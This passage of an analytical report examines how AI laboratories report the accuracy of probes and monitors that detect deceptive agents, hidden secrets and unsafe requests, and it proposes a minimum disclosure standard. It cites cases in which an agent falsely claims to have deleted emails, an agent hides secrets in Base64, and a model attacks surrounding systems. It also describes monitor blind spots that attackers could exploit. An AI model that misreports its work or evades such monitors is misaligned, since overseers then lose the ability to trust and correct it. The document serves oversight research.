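A tighter limit applies if a higher score always means a higher chance that the case is positive. The ROC curve then never bends upwards, so it never rises above a line tangent to it. The largest possible area under such a line gives a minimum TPR, at an FPR of α, of 1 − (1 − AUROC) / (2α) when this is at least 50%, and α / (2 × (1 − AUROC)) otherwise. At an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR of 1%, the minimum is 50%.

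*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides figures to compare with these limits. The benchmark has 477 simulated tasks in everyday applications such as email and shopping, each with some pressure on the agent, such as a corrupted file or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible emails. A language model labelled each run by comparing the agent's report with the record of its actions. The team then replayed runs through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations.

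The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without. The table compares the published TPRs with three predictions from the AUROC. The last prediction assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| FPR | Guaranteed minimum | Minimum if higher scores mean higher odds | Bell-curve estimate | Published TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 24% | 71% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
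| 2% | 0% | 48% | 79% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 58% | 79% | 89% | 100% (37 of 37) |

At a 1% FPR, the bell-curve estimate is almost four times the published TPR and well above 34%, the upper end of the 95% interval for seven out of 37. The guaranteed minimum of zero is much closer to the published TPR than the estimate is.

The comparison is loose because the TPR counts whole runs and the FPR counts single turns. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 15% of harmless runs would have at least one. The AUROC makes a rate that high very unlikely. Rearranging the same inequality gives an upper limit on the FPR per run of (1 − AUROC) / (1 − TPR). At the 1% setting this is 2.6%, or at most seven of the 295 runs, provided that the AUROC and the TPR use the same run-level scores. So either the false alarms are concentrated in a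 few runs, or the turns that Zhang and colleagues used to set the threshold differ from those in the test.

A second detector in the study combines probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Its test set has 39 positive runs, only two more than the test set for false claims alone. At the 5% setting it catches 29 of the 39, and the 10 it misses could easily include both additional runs. Its AUROC of 0.943 is therefore almost no evidence of how well it detects concealment or evasion.

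A reader can't reconstruct the missing calibration curve from an AUROC, a TPR or an FPR, because these depend only on the order of the scores. Precision at a threshold is the average chance that a flagged case is positive, but it doesn't give the chance at any particular score above the threshold. For example, at a prevalence of 0.1%, 8.3% of alarms are right for the probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The top-scoring tenth of those alarms would be 83% positive if it contained all of the true ones, but only 8.3% positive if the scores above the threshold carried no further information. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.99 can't tell which of these applies.

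### No false alarms in 1,489 responses

A result of zero should be reported with the number of cases. With n independent cases and no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / n. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the GPT-6 Astra model never tried to attack surrounding systems in tests where its predecessor did so 56% of the time, but its text doesn't state how many tests there were. The upper limit would be 5.8% with 50 tests and about 0.3% with 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same is true of this result.

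In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) do report the number of responses they tested. They trained probes to detect when an AI agent disguises a password or other secret, for example in Base64, which rewrites data as ordinary characters. Their monitor raised no false alarms in 1,489 responses from four models. This puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 0.20%, or 0.25% with the two-sided interval they report.

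The limit applies to the four models combined. If each model supplied a quarter of the responses, the limit for any one of them is 0.8%. The reader can get this figure either by dividing the pooled limit by one quarter or by recalculating the limit for 372 responses. The limit would be looser still if the models answered the same prompts, because their errors might then be correlated.

The limit also depends on the kind of text. The main description says the responses come from a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests and a collection of harmless prompts that resemble injected instructions, but an appendix describes 1,489 ordinary questions, coding tasks and maths problems. Whichever description is right, the threshold suggests the responses were easy to classify. Revankar and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 1.5% of 500 ordinary responses exceeded. At that rate, 1,489 similar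 responses would give about 22 false alarms, and the chance of none would be negligible.

The monitor did much worse on 46 harmless tasks that involve encoding, such as explaining how Base64 works. Its FPR was 0% for Qwen-7B, 18.8% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Phi-3.5. If such tasks made up 1% of the harmless traffic of an agent built on Phi-3.5, the overall FPR would be at least 1%, five times the upper limit from the 1,489 responses. Revankar and colleagues rightly call the larger test a sanity check and not a tight limit for text about encoding. They also conclude that no linear probe could separate harmless from malicious encoding in Phi-3.5, but an FPR at one threshold is weak evidence for this, because the scores may have shifted upwards with malicious cases still scoring higher than harmless ones. Even for Qwen-7B, zero false alarms in 46 tasks is consistent with a true FPR as high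 as 6.3%.

### An average over five harmless datasets

Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for detecting unsafe requests and unsafe responses in 29 open models. To measure the probes' false-positive rates, Ant Group ran two of its own models on five public datasets: maths problems (MATH and GSM8K), programming tasks (MBPP), school science questions (OpenBookQA) and general instructions (Dolly). The table shows these rates.

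| Dataset | Flash, requests | Flash, responses | Tiny, requests | Tiny, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| MBPP | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.87% | 0.05% |
| Dolly | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| Macro-average | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.04% |

A reader who has only the macro-average m of K slices can infer that the worst slice's rate is at most K × m, because no rate can be negative. For requests to the Flash model, this limit is 5 × 0.08%, or 0.40%, and the worst dataset, Dolly, has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Ant Group publishes all five rates, so readers don't need the limit and can see that the macro-average is low mainly because three of the datasets contain only maths or code and cause no false alarms. If real requests resembled Dolly, a million harmless ones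 would set off about 2,500 false alarms instead of the 800 that the macro-average implies.

The FPRs of zero are less precise than they look. Another guardrail's FPRs on GSM8K, 0.08% and 0.15%, imply a test of about 1,300 problems. Zero false alarms in 1,300 cases is consistent with a true FPR of 0.23%, far above the macro-average of 0.01% for responses. Ant Group calls all of these figures apparent FPRs because nobody has checked every item in the datasets and a few may be unsafe. The published rates are therefore slightly too high, if anything.

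The larger problem is that the five datasets aren't real traffic and contain few requests that sound dangerous. The report does test the probe on XSTest, but gives only an F1 of 0.9012 for the Flash model. Readers can sometimes recover the rates behind such a score. If Ant Group used all 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, the only whole-number counts that give this F1 are 187 unsafe prompts flagged and 28 safe ones. The TPR would then be 93.5% and the FPR 11.2%, about 140 times the macro-average FPR for requests. These inferred counts would change if Ant Group used a different selection of prompts.

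F1 also depends on prevalence. The Flash probe's average F1 for responses is 0.87 on labelled benchmarks and 0.65 on responses that the model generated freely, most of which were safe. Ant Group attributes the low scores in the second test largely to the small number of unsafe responses. The two tests also use different datasets and labels, so a reader can't tell from the F1 scores how much of the drop comes from the probe.

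### What laboratories reported in 2026

The table covers four documents from 2026 in which a laboratory describes probes or classifiers that read activations. Only *Path to Astra* is a release announcement. The others are research or technical reports, which usually have more room for detail.

| Document | Slices | Weights | Operating point | Calibration | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
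| Kramár and colleagues, Google DeepMind | nine, by length, turns and intent | set by judgment | FPR or miss rate for each slice | no curve found | no rate found |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic | no FPR by topic on live traffic | not needed for live traffic | thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of *WildChat* | no curve found | 5.5% escalated, 0.05% flagged |
| Ant Group | five harmless datasets and several safety benchmarks | equal for each dataset | FPRs and F1 scores | no curve found | no rate found |
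| OpenAI, *Path to Astra* | none | none | none | none | none |

Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind show where their probes fail, but not how often such cases occur in use. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measure false alarms at the real frequencies without showing which kinds of cases cause them. A reader can't fill the gaps in one study with results from the other, because the probes, the models and the kinds of misuse are different.

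*Path to Astra* says that OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber misuse, starting with GPT-5.6. The only comparable figure it gives is that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which measures the model's own refusals, not the classifiers. OpenAI also warns users that its safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity. These are in effect two slices with a raised false positive rate, but without the rates, users can't tell how often to expect interruptions.

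OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that a laboratory can report results weighted by how often cases occur in use without releasing any conversations. Before launch, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last response, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. As a check, it simulated the older GPT-5.5 in the same way, and the estimates typically differed from the rates in that model's real traffic by a factor of 1.2. These rates describe the model's answers, not the classifiers, but the same sample of conversations could be used to measure how often a probe raises an alarm.

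The card also states that the sample excludes conversations with images or other media and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of turns and broke the policy ten times as often as the sampled ones, the overall rate would be 24 per 100,000 instead of 8.6. The card also gives results for eight categories of deliberately difficult conversations, and warns that their error rates don't represent average traffic. Publishing both kinds of result, with that warning, is a good example for reports on probes to follow.

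System cards can also include interpretability methods used as research tools. For example, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features, among other methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. When researchers use a feature to investigate a few transcripts, a reader needs to know how they found it and on which inputs they tested its explanation. An FPR on traffic would be the wrong metric for that use.

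### What silence suggests

When a report has no breakdown, a reader may suspect that the results were bad. That suspicion is more justified the more often laboratories publish breakdowns when their results are good. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a probe has a seriously weak slice. If laboratories publish a breakdown 60% of the time when there is no weak slice and 20% of the time when there is one, a missing breakdown raises the chance to 46%. If those rates are 10% and 5%, it raises the chance only to 31%. Few laboratories currently publish full breakdowns for their probes, so a missing breakdown is weak evidence of a bad result, though it will become stronger evidence if breakdowns become standard.

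The simplest explanation for missing slices is that nobody measured them, which can happen even when they contain a lot of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there, and the setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging. A classifier that isn't running misses every attack, and no rate measured on monitored traffic would reveal this. A report therefore needs to include which traffic the monitor covers as well as how it performs on that traffic.

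A slice may also be too small to give a useful rate, but a laboratory can then report the raw counts instead of leaving the slice out.

Publishing rates raises less of a privacy concern than publishing the underlying conversations. A slice with only a handful of customers could still reveal something about them, especially if it combines a rare language with an unusual topic. A laboratory can solve this by setting a minimum number of users per slice. Privacy can also prevent measurement, as with the ChatGPT users whose conversations OpenAI excluded, and then the report should state how much traffic is missing.

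Security is the most serious reason for withholding results. A table with a miss rate of 88% for very long prompts would show attackers what to send. Secrecy protects more when the monitor only flags conversations for later review than when it visibly blocks requests, because an attacker who can see what gets blocked could find a gap that large by trying a few formats. Security is a poor explanation for missing FPRs, though, because knowing how often the monitor wrongly flags Swahili speakers' requests gives an attacker little help.

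Figures may also be missing for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it removed text from its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 because the text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit doesn't justify. Traffic shares by language or product could well be withheld for the second reason, since competitors would like to know them.

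Marking an omission is much better for readers than leaving something out silently. The table of contents of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix only as redacted, so readers at least know that something is missing. Without such marks, readers judging the whole document have to trust that nothing important was left out. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the company's August 2026 report moderately good news, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

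### Partial disclosure

Laboratories can publish much of what readers need without naming a weak slice. Suppose a probe has a pooled miss rate of 10%, and every slice on the laboratory's list makes up at least 5% of the attacks in the test. The probe could still miss every attack in one of the slices. If the laboratory adds that no slice has a miss rate above 30%, the highest rate a reader has to allow for falls from 100% to 30%, while attackers learn that a weak slice exists but not which one it is. This works only if the laboratory also publishes the list of slices, because it could otherwise lower the worst reported rate by leaving out difficult cases.

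A company that doesn't want to reveal that 3.2% of its requests are in Arabic can report the share as "between 1% and 5%", which is enough for a reader to calculate the highest and lowest possible weighted FPR.

Merging slices protects small groups but hides differences between them. If three languages each have 2% of the harmless cases and their combined FPR is 5%, one of them could have an FPR of 15%. Laboratories should merge slices that they expect to behave alike, and should check this first. A group of "other languages" that contains both Dutch and Amharic would be a bad choice, because probes perform very differently on well-resourced and low-resource languages.

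Independent reviewers can see material withheld from the public. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised some external reviewers access. Such a review can confirm that a laboratory had a defensible reason to remove a passage. To confirm that a probe works on the hidden slices, reviewers also need the slice definitions, the counts and preferably the scores for every test case. They should then publish a conclusion that readers can use, such as whether any slice exceeds a stated miss rate.

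### A minimum report

The table lists the information a reader needs to avoid relying on the limits above. The summary fits on one page if the slice results go into an attached table. The last column gives a substitute for results that a laboratory has good reason to withhold.

| Item | Full entry | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and labels | What counts as one case, where positives and negatives come from, who labelled them and how often labellers disagreed | The unit, and a general description of the sources |
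| Probe | Model version, layer, method of combining token scores, and training data | Type of probe and date of the last change |
| Operating point | Threshold, the data used to set it, and the TPR and FPR with 95% intervals | TPR at a stated FPR |
| Slices | Numbers of positives and negatives, TPR and FPR for each language, length band, format and topic | Merged slices with their sizes, and the worst rate without the slice's name |
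| Hard negatives | FPR for each kind, separate from everyday requests | One FPR for all hard negatives |
| Combinations | TPR and FPR for combinations that the developers have reason to suspect | Number of combinations tested and the worst rate |
| Weights | Each slice's share of harmless use and of attacks, with sources and dates, and the weighted FPR and TPR | Ranges for the shares, and the highest and lowest weighted rates |
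| Prevalence | Estimated range, with precision at both ends | Precision at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% |
| Calibration | Curve at a stated prevalence, overall and for the largest slices | A warning that the scores are ranks and not probabilities |
| Live traffic | Number of cases scored, share flagged, dates, and traffic that the monitor doesn't cover | Share flagged to the nearest power of ten, and the share of traffic not covered |
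| Omissions | Each missing result, the reason, and who outside the laboratory has seen it | The number of omissions and the reasons for them |
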